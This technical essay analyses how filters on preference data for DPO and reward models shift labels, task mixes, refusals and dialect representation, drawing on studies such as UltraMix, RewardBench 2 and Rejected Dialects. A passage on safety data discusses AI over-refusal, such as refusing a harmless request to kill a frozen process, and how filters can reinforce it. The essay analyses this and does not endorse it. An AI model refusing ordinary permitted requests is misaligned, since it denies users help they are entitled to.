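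That 2% doesn't estimate the error rate in HH-RLHF, because new annotators will tend to agree that a plainly wrong label is wrong, and such pairs won't appear in the low-agreement group. The result does show that low agreement is a poor sign of a mistake. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also recommends removing pairs on which fewer than 70% of annotators agree. On this evidence, that rule would mostly remove pairs that reflect differences of opinion.

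Yeh and colleagues also examined pairs in which annotators agreed that both responses were bad. Harmful suggestions accounted for 39% of these and false or irrelevant content for 36%. In one pair, a user plans to rob a neighbour's house, and both responses help. The original annotators had no option to reject both, so their labels may have been random. Flipping or softening the label doesn't make such a pair safe to learn from, so developers have to drop it or write a better response.

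### What models do with ties

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested what happens when DPO data include ties. They had a model translate each Chinese sentence into English 32 times, then scored the translations with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring translations as a clear preference, and the two with the closest scores as a tie. In the tied pair, they labelled the slightly higher-scoring translation as chosen.

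Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made translations worse, though it also kept the model closer to its reference. Results were similar for French translation and for summaries of Reddit posts. This supports the common practice of leaving ties out of DPO. But a model trained only on clear pairs did not learn to recognise ties. On new tied pairs, it gave one response an almost 100% probability of being better, with no consistent direction. Its implicit gaps on these pairs averaged 0.7, with a standard deviation of 13.2. Developers who use small implicit gaps to find ties will therefore miss most of them if the model has never trained on ties.

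Chen and colleagues changed the loss to allow for a third outcome. In one version, based on a 1967 model by Rao and Kupper, a response wins only if its lead exceeds a threshold $\alpha_{RK}$, which is separate from the smoothing constant above:

$$P(y_c \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\hat g - \alpha_{RK}), \qquad P(y_r \text{ wins}) = \sigma(-\hat g - \alpha_{RK})$$

The remaining probability is that of a tie. The researchers set $\alpha_{RK}$ to $\log 3$, so at an implicit gap of zero each response has a 25% chance of winning and the chance of a tie is 50%. At a gap of 3, the chosen response has an 87% chance of winning and the chance of a tie is 11%. Training on a tied pair pulls the gap towards zero, whereas ordinary DPO pushes it up.

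With this loss, adding ties no longer reduced performance. The model also correctly identified 72% of new tied pairs and 75% of clear ones, compared with 33% and 87% for a model trained with ordinary DPO on clear pairs. However, the ties were defined by BLEURT scores, so some of these pairs may have differed in subtle ways that BLEURT could not measure.

### Sorting pairs during training

Some newer methods try to distinguish hard examples from wrong labels while the model trains. They can catch the most obvious errors. In an example from *RE-PO* (2025), the prompt asks for only a category number. The chosen response starts with the right number but then adds a long series of unrelated problems and solutions. The method gave this label a confidence of only 0.037, so the pair had very little influence on training.

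Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, sort each pair into three cases: clean, flipped or tied. They first convert its implicit gap into a z-score, $z$, using a running mean and standard deviation from recent training batches. A high $z$ is evidence for a clean label, a very low $z$ for a flipped one and a $z$ near zero for a tie. The three cases get weights proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{clean}}\,e^{z/\tau_1}, \qquad \pi_{\text{flip}}\,e^{-z/\tau_1}, \qquad \pi_{\text{tie}}\,e^{-|z|/\tau_2}$$

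where each $\pi$ is a starting weight and the constants $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ control how quickly the weights respond to $z$. The training loss then reinforces the label, reverses it or shrinks the gap, in proportion to the weights. Training starts with ordinary DPO, and the correction stays weak for any pair without one dominant case.

The weakness is that $z$ measures a pair's gap relative to the average gap. Suppose the average implicit gap is 2, with a standard deviation of 1, and the model orders a hard pair correctly with a gap of 0.5. Its $z$ is −1.5, and with equal starting weights and both constants at 1, the flipped case gets a weight of 91%. The method would then train the model to reverse a preference that it had learnt correctly. With equal starting weights, a tie can also never get the largest weight, so the method can recognise ties only if they are given a higher starting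 weight.

In 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, PLC-DPO had an average win rate of 60.5% against ordinary DPO, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. This improvement could come from softening the loss on difficult pairs as well as from identifying wrong labels. Cho and colleagues also report that the method distinguished flipped pairs from weak preferences when they added artificial errors and ties. But if the artificial errors were spread evenly over the dataset, many would have been on easy pairs, where a wrong label is easiest to detect.

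Selecting pairs by the model's confidence hasn't solved the problem either. In the activation-probe study, keeping the probe's most confident labels improved label accuracy only marginally, so the researchers labelled every pair instead. On HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, the errors were concentrated in pairs of similar length, where the researchers considered preferences the most subjective.

Even if a filter could detect every wrong label, we would still have to decide whether to keep hard pairs. *Learning More from Less* (2026) trained a model with DPO on synthetic pairs about charts. The pairs were made by changing only the parts of a chart that determine the answer, so their labels should be almost free of errors. On CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, the model scored 69.3 overall when trained on the less similar half of the pairs, 61.8 when trained on the more similar half,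 and 67.1 when trained on all of them. The more similar pairs therefore seem to have harmed training, although their labels were probably correct.

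## Which tasks lose examples when one filter is applied to a mixed dataset?

A filter can raise the average quality of a dataset while removing most of its examples of one task. Many preference datasets mix factual questions, mathematics, code, role play and other tasks, and a reward model may score some of these lower than others or judge them less accurately. The main example in this section is UltraMix, a filtered mixture that Djuhera and colleagues built from five open DPO datasets.

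### The UltraMix recipe

TuluDPO, the largest of the five datasets, has 272,898 pairs and covers many tasks. UltraFeedback has about 60,000 pairs, Code-Preference-Pairs 55,000, ORPO 44,000 and HelpSteer2 11,000. ORPO is a general mixture named after a training method.

The team first had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct assign each prompt to one of 12 tasks and rate its difficulty and its quality, meaning how clear and specific it was. FsfairX scored both responses. The filter then had three steps:

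1. Keep a pair only if its prompt is "good" or "excellent" and harder than "very easy", and its chosen response outscores the rejected one.
2. Within each dataset, keep only the pairs whose chosen response scores above the 25th percentile. For Code-Preference-Pairs the cutoff is the 80th percentile, so that code does not dominate the mixture.
3. If a prompt appears more than once, keep the pair whose chosen response scores highest.

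The filtering left 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than TuluDPO alone. The percentiles are computed separately for each dataset, so no dataset can disappear just because its scores are low. But the same cutoff still applies to every task within a dataset.

### What went missing

In the paper's main-text table, information seeking (requests for facts, explanations or summaries) makes up 48.6% of TuluDPO but 28.5% of the first mixture. Reasoning drops from 19.0% to 5.8%. Djuhera and colleagues call these relative reductions of 20% and 13%, but those figures are percentage points, and the relative reductions are 41% and 69%.

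The paper's appendix gives different shares for the same datasets, and its losses are much smaller.

| Task | TuluDPO, main text | First mixture, main text | TuluDPO, appendix | First mixture, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 48.6% | 28.5% | 38.3% | 31.4% |
| Reasoning | 19.0% | 5.8% | 9.1% | 5.6% |
| Mathematics | 5.3% | 24.8% | 16.7% | 18.6% |
| Coding | 12.7% | 17.3% | 12.4% | 21.5% |

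The appendix is more credible than the main text because it matches the paper's first chart of the datasets and the main text's figures for mathematics are impossible. If only 5.3% of TuluDPO were mathematics, all five datasets together would contain about 30,000 mathematical pairs. But the first mixture is 24.8% mathematics, or about 42,000 pairs, and the recipe only selects pairs from those datasets.

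Retention rates show the filter's effect on each task better than changes in share do, because almost a third of the first mixture came from the other four datasets. The estimates below come from multiplying the appendix shares by the size of each dataset. The last column is for the final mixture, after the team had added more pairs.

| Task | Pairs in the five datasets | Pairs in the first mixture | Retention rate | Retention rate, final mixture |
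|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61,000 | 32,000 | 52% | 59% |
| Creative writing | 34,000 | 16,000 | 49% | 50% |
| Coding | 101,000 | 37,000 | 36% | 39% |
| Information seeking | 156,000 | 53,000 | 34% | 40% |
| Reasoning | 33,000 | 10,000 | 29% | 42% |
| Role playing | 6,000 | 1,500 | 25% | 34% |
| All tasks | 443,000 | 170,000 | 38% | 43% |

The low figure for coding comes from the 80th-percentile cutoff on Code-Preference-Pairs. Of the coding pairs in the other four datasets, about 57% survived.

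Duplicates explain part of the difference between the other tasks. TuluDPO contains many UltraFeedback prompts, and almost half of UltraFeedback is information seeking, so removing duplicates affects that task most. But the filter also removed a larger share of some tasks than others. Even if every UltraFeedback prompt were a copy, 42% of the unique information-seeking pairs would have survived, compared with 54% of the mathematical pairs and 35% of the reasoning pairs.

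### What happened to the trained models

Djuhera and colleagues trained eight models on each dataset and tested them on 14 benchmarks. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. HumanEval tests whether it can write short programs, and MATH contains harder problems than GSM8K. TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions, and BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The second column is for TuluDPO after removing only the pairs whose rejected response scored higher than the chosen one.

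| Benchmark | TuluDPO | TuluDPO, disagreements dropped | First mixture (170,000) | Second mixture (187,000) | Final mixture (190,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 80.35 | 80.74 | 79.38 | 80.19 | 81.13 |
| HumanEval | 67.24 | 68.76 | 65.61 | 68.06 | 69.05 |
| MATH | 22.66 | 22.79 | 21.22 | 22.03 | 23.56 |
| GSM8K | 79.48 | 80.74 | 79.98 | 80.93 | 82.48 |
| TruthfulQA | 56.78 | 61.31 | 61.45 | 63.85 | 63.32 |
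| BBH | 40.46 | 43.93 | 44.68 | 44.21 | 44.96 |
| Average of all 14 | 53.96 | 54.94 | 54.16 | 55.36 | 56.04 |

The first mixture had a slightly higher average than TuluDPO, but it did worse on nine of the 14 benchmarks. The whole gain came from TruthfulQA and BBH, and the average of the other 12 fell by about half a point. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have concluded that the filter had worked.

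The losses are small, and not all of them are reliable. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a fall of 1.63 points amounts to fewer than three problems, and only three of the eight models did worse on it. The IFEval result is more convincing because seven of the eight models scored lower, by 0.2 to 1.5 points.

A benchmark score can also fall when there is no shortage of examples for its task. According to the appendix, the first mixture contains slightly more coding pairs than TuluDPO, yet Llama's HumanEval score fell. The mixture contains about 30% fewer mathematical pairs, and Llama's MATH score fell, but Qwen-2.5-7B's rose from 43.13 to 47.55. Djuhera and colleagues think the missing information-seeking and reasoning pairs teach models to follow instructions, which also helps with other tasks.

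The second column of the table shows the effect of only dropping disagreements from TuluDPO. This raised Llama's scores on IFEval, HumanEval and MATH, and produced most of the gains on TruthfulQA and BBH. Qwen improved on the same five benchmarks. Comparing the two scores therefore doesn't seem to have caused the losses on instructions and code. They more likely came from the prompt-quality rule, the minimum score for the chosen response, the removal of duplicates, or the pairs from the weaker datasets. Llama's average was also higher with the one-step filter on TuluDPO than with the first mixture.

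Other tests in the appendix are harder to reconcile with this. The team also built versions of the mixture without some of the filters.

| Training data | Llama average | Qwen average |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO, unfiltered | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| Mixture, score filter only | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| Mixture, prompt-quality filter only | 53.29 | 58.18 |
| Mixture, quality and task rules but no score filter | 52.86 | 58.79 |
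| UltraMix, full recipe | 56.04 | 62.05 |

Djuhera and colleagues conclude that the filters work only in combination, but dropping disagreements had improved each of the five datasets separately, for both models. With the score filter only, Llama trained on the mixture scored 13.82 on MATH, lower than when it was trained on any one of the five datasets filtered the same way. Pooling the datasets might be expected to give a result in between. The paper does not explain the difference, so we can't tell from these two sets of results how much each filter contributes.

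### Putting examples back

To recover the lost skills, the team added pairs in two stages. The main text describes the first 17,000 as mathematics and code, but the appendix describes them as high-scoring pairs from all five datasets. The appendix's description fits the task shares better, because mathematical and coding pairs increased by only about 7,000 in total. The second stage added 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs whose chosen responses scored above the 70th percentile. To find them, the team had to relax its prompt-quality rule and accept prompts rated only "average".

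The final mixture is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and contains about 40% fewer information-seeking pairs, yet it did better on IFEval and on the overall average for all eight models. A filter can therefore remove many examples of a task without harming performance on it, if enough useful ones remain.

The result is weaker evidence for the 3,000 added pairs themselves. Judging by the source percentages in the appendix, the number of pairs from TuluDPO rose by about 12,000 in the last stage, while those from UltraFeedback fell by about 9,000. Removing duplicates again may have replaced UltraFeedback pairs with TuluDPO pairs that share the same prompts. Djuhera and colleagues say the responses in such duplicates differ mostly in style, but 9,000 replacements could still affect the results. A fairer test would hold the sources fixed and compare the 3,000 selected pairs with 3,000 random ones.

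### Why one cutoff removes different shares

One reason a task may lose more examples than others is that reward models may give it lower scores. Suppose half a dataset is information seeking and half is creative writing. Both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but the mean is 0 for information seeking and 1 for creative writing. A cutoff at the 25th percentile of the whole dataset removes 40% of the information-seeking pairs and 10% of the creative ones. As with the offsets between prompts, we can't tell from the scores alone whether the information-seeking responses are worse.

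The scores in the UltraMix study also rose with the rated quality and difficulty of the prompt. A minimum score therefore tends to remove pairs with vague or easy prompts, even those that pass the prompt-quality rule. A task in which people often ask short, simple questions will lose more examples than one with long, detailed prompts.

The reward model's accuracy also matters, especially for rules based on the score gap. *RewardBench 2* gives a reward model four responses to a prompt, only one of which is correct, and measures how often the correct one scores highest. Guessing would give 25%. The table shows the results for two reward models from the same developer and a rough estimate of how many correctly labelled pairs each would order wrongly. A filter that drops negative gaps would discard these pairs. The estimate assumes that the four scores vary independently with the same normal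 spread, and that only the correct response has a higher mean.

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Correct pairs it would drop | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Correct pairs it would drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions | 40.3% | 35% | 66.3% | 17% |
| Mathematics | 70.5% | 14% | 77.6% | 10% |
| Factual accuracy | 73.7% | 12% | 84.6% | 7% |
| Answering the question asked | 93.2% | 3% | 98.4% | 1% |
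| Refusing harmful requests | 94.2% | 2% | 96.7% | 1% |

The newer model had the highest average score in the benchmark's published results, but it would drop about 17 times as many correct pairs for precise instructions as for harmful requests. If 20% of the labels in each domain were wrong, about 12% of the precise-instruction pairs that remained after the older model's filter would have wrong labels, compared with 0.5% of the remaining safety pairs.

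These figures can't be applied directly to another dataset, because accuracy also depends on how the wrong responses were made. In the UltraMix study, FsfairX agreed with the labels in Code-Preference-Pairs more often than in the other four datasets. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that a missing feature or a syntax error is easier to detect than the subtler differences between two general answers. Precise instructions are the weakest domain in the table, but dropping pairs from TuluDPO when the reward model disagreed with their labels did not lower the IFEval score, so a filter can discard many correct pairs in a domain and still leave enough to train on.

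Changing the reward model also changes which domain loses most. *RewardBench 2* compares two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model, each trained on a different preference dataset. The version trained on the Tulu data scored 74.3% on factual accuracy and 71.3% on answering the question asked, while the version trained on the Skywork data scored 62.9% and 93.7%. Their overall averages were only three points apart, so a developer comparing averages would not see that the Skywork version is much worse at recognising false claims and the Tulu version is much worse at recognising irrelevant answers.

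A reward model's accuracy by domain predicts how well it selects responses. In another experiment, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses that a single language model had written to prompts from seven other benchmarks. The reward models' average scores on *RewardBench 2* correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they picked. Accuracy in the factuality domain was the most predictive, and accuracy in mathematics was particularly predictive for mathematical and coding tasks. Rejection sampling selects responses in the same way, so a reward model that is weak in one domain will probably select worse training data there.

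### Mathematics

The filter kept a larger share of pairs in mathematics than in most other UltraMix tasks, but that doesn't mean it kept the right ones. The older Skywork model in the table above scored wrong GSM8K solutions above the reference in more than 12% of cases. The best reward model that *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* tested, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, did so in 3.11% of cases. On 4,919 problems from MetaMathQA, a harder collection, its rate was 2.76%.

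These rates may understate the problem. The researchers sorted all the solutions, including the correct ones, into four outcomes, and the percentages appear to be shares of that total. If a quarter of the solutions were wrong, a rate of 3.11% would mean that about one wrong solution in eight outscored the reference.

A confident error of this kind can also remove useful DPO data. If the wrong solution is the rejected response in a correctly labelled pair, the gap is negative, so the filter drops a pair that could have taught the model to avoid a convincing mistake.

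The researchers avoided this by checking the final answers before using the reward model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated five solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept a problem only if two or three were correct. They then used the reward model to select the highest-scoring correct solution as the chosen response and the highest-scoring incorrect one as the rejected response. Even if the incorrect solution scored higher, the pair stayed in the dataset with the right label. With the best way of generating solutions, training on 1,293 such pairs raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 76.1% to 81.2% with DPO, and to 83.2% with SimPO, a related method that needs no reference model.

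This rule has its own effect on hard examples. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that two or three of five are correct is

$$P(\text{keep}) = 10p^2(1-p)^3 + 10p^3(1-p)^2 = 10p^2(1-p)^2$$

The chance that a problem survives the filter is 63% if the model solves it half the time, 26% if it solves it one time in five, and 8% if it solves it one time in ten. Problems that the model almost always solves are as likely to be removed as those it almost never solves. In the experiment, between 17% and 30% of problems survived, depending on how the solutions were generated. The labels are much more reliable than a reward model's, but the training set still contains few of the problems that the model finds hardest.

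### Refusals and harmful responses

None of the 14 benchmarks used to evaluate UltraMix measures whether a model refuses harmful requests or answers harmless ones, so the models could have become more or less willing to help with something dangerous without any change in the reported averages. Djuhera and colleagues labelled their data for safety and found that 95–98% of each dataset was safe, which would leave between about 5,000 and 14,000 unsafe pairs in TuluDPO. They did not use these labels in the recipe, because they had found no significant link between safety labels and benchmark performance in earlier work on SFT data.

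The high safety scores on *RewardBench 2* offer only limited reassurance, because the test can't detect a preference for refusing too much. Each safety question has one response that refuses and three that comply. In one example, a user asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the correct response declines because of the risk of infection and scarring. A reward model that scored every refusal above every answer would get full marks.

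Filtering with such a reward model could make over-refusal worse. Suppose a prompt asks how to kill a frozen process on a computer. The chosen response explains the command, and the rejected one refuses because the prompt contains the word "kill". If the reward model scores the refusal higher, the gap is negative and the filter removes the pair, even though training on it would have taught the model not to refuse a harmless request.

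A minimum score can have the opposite effect, as the loss of refused prompts from WildChat suggested. Suppose a refusal scores −1 and a harmful answer to the same prompt scores −5. The gap of 4 strongly supports the label, so the pair passes the first step of the UltraMix recipe. But if the 25th percentile of chosen scores is 0, the second step removes it. The filter can therefore remove most of the refusals even when the reward model orders every safety pair correctly.

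The two effects can partly cancel out. Take a hypothetical dataset with 1,000 pairs in which refusing is right and 1,000 in which answering is right. If the reward model orders 98% of the first group and 70% of the second correctly, dropping pairs with negative gaps leaves 980 and 700, so the share in which refusing is right rises from 50% to 58%. If a minimum score then removes 60% of the remaining pairs in the first group and 25% in the second, 392 and 525 are left, and the share falls to 43%. Whether the share rises or falls overall depends on which rule removes more, and small changes to a rule may have a large effect, as the committee-voting results on PKU-SafeRLHF suggested.

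A minimum-gap rule can keep pairs in which both responses are harmful, like the robbery example from HH-RLHF. If one response gives clearer instructions, the reward model may score it 3 points higher, which easily passes the rule. DPO would then teach the model to prefer the clearer instructions rather than to refuse. A minimum score removes such a pair only if the reward model has learnt to give harmful answers low scores.

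A pair of responses with low scores might contain two harmful answers, which a developer would want to remove, or two refusals, one curt and one that explains the risk and suggests a safer alternative. The pair of refusals could teach a model to refuse more helpfully, but a minimum score removes both pairs. Developers need a separate safety label for each response to tell these cases apart.

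## Do these filters remove minority dialects and minority preferences?

A filter can remove text in a minority dialect, such as a request written in African American Language (AAL), the variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. It can also remove minority preferences, such as a liking for blunt answers where most annotators prefer diplomatic ones. The two losses need separate evidence because a person's dialect doesn't determine which answers they prefer.

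### How reward models score African American Language

In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire, Aysola and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 preference pairs from RewardBench, leaving out programming tasks. They translated each prompt and both responses into African American Language (AAL), using grammar and spelling rules that AAL speakers had checked. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?". They kept the original preference labels.

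All 17 reward models ordered fewer pairs correctly after translation into African American Language (AAL). Their average accuracy fell from 78% to 74%. The largest drop was 7 percentage points, and 12 of the 17 drops were statistically significant. On the iPhone prompt, one model scored a refusal above the answer "1234" in standard English but below it in AAL. FsfairX, the reward model behind UltraMix, lost only 2 points, which could be chance.

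Mire and colleagues also compared each response's score with the score of its translation into African American Language (AAL). All 17 models scored the standard English version higher on average, even when the prompt was in AAL. Results were mixed on 2,365 texts that people had written in AAL, mostly tweets, each with a human translation into standard English. Six models scored the standard version significantly higher, nine scored the AAL version higher, and two showed no clear difference. Some of the penalty on the translated responses may therefore come from the translation rules, whose spelling changes AAL speakers had rated only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The tweets are also limited as a test, because they came without prompts and are unlike the text that reward models usually score.

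A newer study gives good reason to doubt that reward models uniformly penalise AAL. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) had ten reward models score the correct answers to 1,200 reasoning problems, each written in both standard English and AAL. The answer was identical in both versions, so any difference in score came from the dialect of the prompt. Five models scored the answers significantly higher after the standard English prompts, three scored them significantly higher after the AAL prompts, and two showed no significant difference.

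The direction of the difference in scores also changed with the task. The table shows averages over all ten models, and a positive number means the score was higher after the standard prompt.

| Task | Standard minus AAL | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 | yes |
| Mathematics | +0.04 | no |
| Logic | −0.08 | yes |
| Planning | −0.14 | yes |

These effects are small. The average difference was at most a quarter of the standard deviation of the paired differences in every task. Individual models could show larger effects, and the published test statistics imply about 0.42 standard deviations for the most affected one, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

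Even closely related reward models disagreed. One that the research institute Ai2 built on the base version of Llama 8B favoured standard prompts by 0.41 points, while one built on the instruction-tuned version favoured AAL prompts by 0.19. Elle also scored isolated words and word fragments as answers to a fixed question. Those found only in dialect text scored higher on average than those found only in standard text, so how a reward model scores single words does not predict how it scores whole requests.

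The two studies are compatible because Mire and colleagues found that every model was less accurate at ordering two responses in African American Language (AAL), which Elle did not test. But a developer cannot correct for dialect by adding a fixed number of points to every AAL example, because for some models and tasks the correction would have the wrong sign.

### Which filters each finding affects

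The difference that Elle measured comes from the prompt, like the arbitrary constant $c(x)$, so it affects a cutoff on the score. Suppose the Skywork Qwen model scores two responses 1.3 and 0.3 after a standard prompt, and both scores drop by its average difference of 0.48 when the prompt is in AAL, to 0.82 and −0.18. A cutoff of 1 on single responses now removes the better one too. The gap between the scores is still 1, so a filter on preference pairs treats both versions of the prompt the same. Scaling within each prompt also removes the difference. These conclusions assume that the dialect shifts both scores equally, which Elle's experiment could not test because it used one answer per problem.

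When a reward model is less accurate on AAL pairs, a gap filter drops more of them, and if the labels remain correct after translation, all the extra pairs dropped would be correctly labelled. Dropping every pair with a negative gap would then keep about 78% of the standard pairs and 74% of the same pairs in AAL, averaged over the 17 models. Two models lost 7 points of accuracy, and the more accurate of them would keep 82% and 75%.

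The dialect of the response matters for both kinds of filter. A minimum score on supervised fine-tuning data could remove responses in African American Language (AAL). In preference data, suppose an AAL speaker chooses a reply in AAL over one in standard English. A reward model that favours standard English will shrink the gap between the chosen and rejected replies' scores, and may make it negative, whereas the opposite choice would get a larger gap. A filter that drops pairs with small or negative gaps would then remove the evidence that some users want replies in their own dialect. It is uncertain how many users do. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers found a chatbot that used AAL less desirable than one that used standard English.

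Language models write most of the responses in current preference datasets, presumably in standard English, so dialect probably enters mainly through prompts. Elle's design is therefore closer to the usual case, although reasoning problems are only part of what people ask.

Dialect could also affect filters that remove prompts the trained model handles badly. Elle found that Llama 8B, reasoning step by step, solved 55.9% of the problems in standard English and 50.2% in AAL. A filter on the average quality of a model's responses would therefore tend to remove more of the AAL prompts, even if the reward model judged every response perfectly.

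Filters that use a language model's own probabilities can also penalise dialect. Nine base models assigned the AAL text a lower log-probability, by an average of 0.56 per token, which adds up to 56 over 100 tokens. If only the chosen response were in AAL, a filter on the difference in total log-probability, like the one in *P²-DPO*, could reject the pair for its dialect alone.

### How a cutoff enlarges a small shift

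As with tasks, a difference in average scores between groups of people leads to different retention rates, and a stricter cutoff makes the disparity larger. Suppose two groups' scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, but the minority group's mean is lower by $\delta$. If the cutoff keeps a share $p$ of the majority's examples, the share it keeps of the group's is

$$p_{\text{group}} = 1 - \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-p) + \delta\big)$$

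where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

| Majority's examples kept | Group's kept, $\delta = 0.3$ | Group's rate relative to the majority's | Group's kept, $\delta = 0.11$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71% | 88% | 77% |
| 25% | 16.5% | 66% | 21.6% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 52% | 4.0% |

With a shift of 0.3, a lenient cutoff removes about an eighth of the group's examples that it would have kept without the shift, and the strictest cutoff removes almost half. A group that made up 5% of the dataset would make up 2.7% after the strictest cutoff. The shift is the same in every row, but the loss grows as the cutoff gets stricter because normal distributions thin out quickly in the tail, where a small shift removes a larger proportion of what remains. If the reward model instead scored the group 0.3 higher, a cutoff that keeps 5% of the majority's examples would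 keep 8.9% of the group's.

These shifts are illustrations, not estimates. Elle's effect sizes cannot simply replace $\delta$, because they divide the average difference by the standard deviation of the paired differences, whereas the calculation needs the standard deviation of the scores themselves. If scores for the two versions have equal spread and a correlation of $\rho$, an effect of $d$ converts as follows:

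$$\delta = d\,\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, an effect of 0.25 becomes a shift of 0.11, which gives the last column of the table. With $\rho = 0.5$, the shift is the full 0.25. A developer would have to measure the correlation on matched prompts. Real groups also ask about different things, so their average scores may differ for reasons unrelated to dialect.

### Has anyone measured what a real filter keeps?

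No study appears to have measured how much data from each dialect or demographic group remains after a reward-model filter is applied to real post-training data. Mire and colleagues tested reward models without filtering a dataset, as did Elle. Djuhera and colleagues did filter one, but they report how often the reward model agreed with the labels for each task category, not for each dialect or demographic group.

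The closest comparison of real filters comes from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge collections of text. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied 12 mostly English pretraining collections and found that most automated filters for language, toxicity and quality were more likely to keep standard English than African American Language (AAL). Those filters are not reward models, so the result is a reason to run the same test on post-training data, but it doesn't predict the outcome.

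Such a test might need extra data. In the collection with the least AAL, only 0.007% of documents contained it. At that proportion, a preference dataset the size of TuluDPO would have about 19 AAL prompts, too few to estimate a retention rate. Matched translations avoid this shortage, but they may not sound natural.

### Why minority judgements look like mistakes

A reward model trained on everyone's labels learns one gap for each pair, whoever is judging. Suppose a dataset contains many similar pairs with one label each. Nine-tenths of the annotators belong to a majority that prefers response A 80% of the time, and the rest belong to a minority that prefers A only 20% of the time. The proportion of all labels that favour A is

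$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

A reward model that fits these labels perfectly learns a gap of 1.05 in A's favour. Any label for B has a gap of −1.05, so a filter that drops negative gaps removes it. The filter keeps 80% of the majority's labels and 20% of the minority's. The remaining minority labels all favour A, the majority's usual choice, so even a quota for minority examples would not necessarily preserve the minority's preferences.

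Nobody in this example made a mistake. But a developer who assumed that 20% of labels were wrong, and applied the earlier formula for flagged labels, would put the chance of an error at 42% for every choice of B. Inspecting the discarded labels might not reveal the problem. The filter removes 26 of every 100 labels, and 18 of those come from the majority because it is so much larger, even though the minority loses a far greater proportion of its own labels.

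There is direct evidence that reward models fit some groups' opinions better than others'. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared reward models with people's views on controversial topics. The models matched the views of several demographic groups poorly and sometimes systematically rewarded harmful stereotypes. Using prompts to steer the scores towards a particular group did not solve the problem.

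Results by country come closer to a retention rate. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries held conversations with language models and rated the replies. The researchers turned the ratings into preference pairs and checked how often two public reward models scored the preferred reply higher. A filter that drops pairs with negative score gaps would keep the percentages of pairs shown in the table.

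| Country | OpenAssistant reward model | Tülu 3 reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 52% | 52% |
| Chile | 55% | 64% |
| New Zealand | 57% | 62% |
| Australia | 60% | 66% |
| Canada | 60% | 69% |
| Israel | 63% | 63% |
| South Africa | 64% | 63% |

With Tülu 3, the filter would keep 69% of the Canadian pairs and 52% of the Mexican ones. Judging from the exact percentages, the Mexican test set appears to have had only about 122 pairs, which would make the 52% uncertain by about 9 points either way. The smaller difference between Mexico and Canada under OpenAssistant could be due to chance.

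The table also has no majority group for comparison, because Oh and colleagues excluded the United States and the United Kingdom, which they considered to represent majority opinion. Some of the disagreement will reflect near-ties, such as a Chilean pair in which the annotator rated the two replies 94 and 93. The figures therefore show that a filter could keep quite different shares of pairs from different countries, but not that it would keep fewer pairs from these seven than from the United States.

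### What the base model contributes

A reward model gets its preferences from the language model it is built on as well as from the labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Llama and some on Gemma. They posed questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and took words from lists that psychologists use to study values, ranking them by the scores the models gave them.

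The Llama models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than the Gemma models did, while the Gemma models ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher. Psychologists call these values agency and communion. The difference was medium-sized (Cohen's $d$ between 0.40 and 0.43) and reversed, as expected, when the question was about the worst thing ever. The same contrast appeared in the original language models' word probabilities before reward-model training.

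To rule out differences in training data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical preference pairs and settings. On about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In runs with varying amounts of data, the two became close only with around 100,000 pairs or more. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Two public reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training had included an extra term that may have preserved more of the base model.

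A reward model's base model could affect which judgements a filter treats as errors. Suppose an annotator from a close-knit community prefers advice to stay near an ageing parent over advice to take a better job abroad. A Gemma-based reward model might score the preferred advice slightly higher than the alternative, and a Llama-based one slightly lower, even if both had learnt from the same annotators. The experiments tested one-word answers, so they do not show how often this happens. Developers could find out by running the same filter with two reward models that differ only in their base model, then reading the pairs that the filter discards with just one of them.

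### Keeping the disagreements

Oh and colleagues reverse the usual filter. They want a separate reward model for each country, and they reason that pairs on which a general-purpose reward model already agrees with the country's annotators have little to add. With $r_{\text{glo}}$ as the general-purpose model's score, they keep a pair only if

$$\sigma\big(r_{\text{glo}}(x,y_c) - r_{\text{glo}}(x,y_r)\big) < \tau$$

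Setting $\tau$ to 0.5 keeps the pairs with negative gaps, the same pairs that the usual filter would remove. Setting it to 0.7 also keeps pairs with gaps up to 0.85, where the model's scores agree only weakly with the label.

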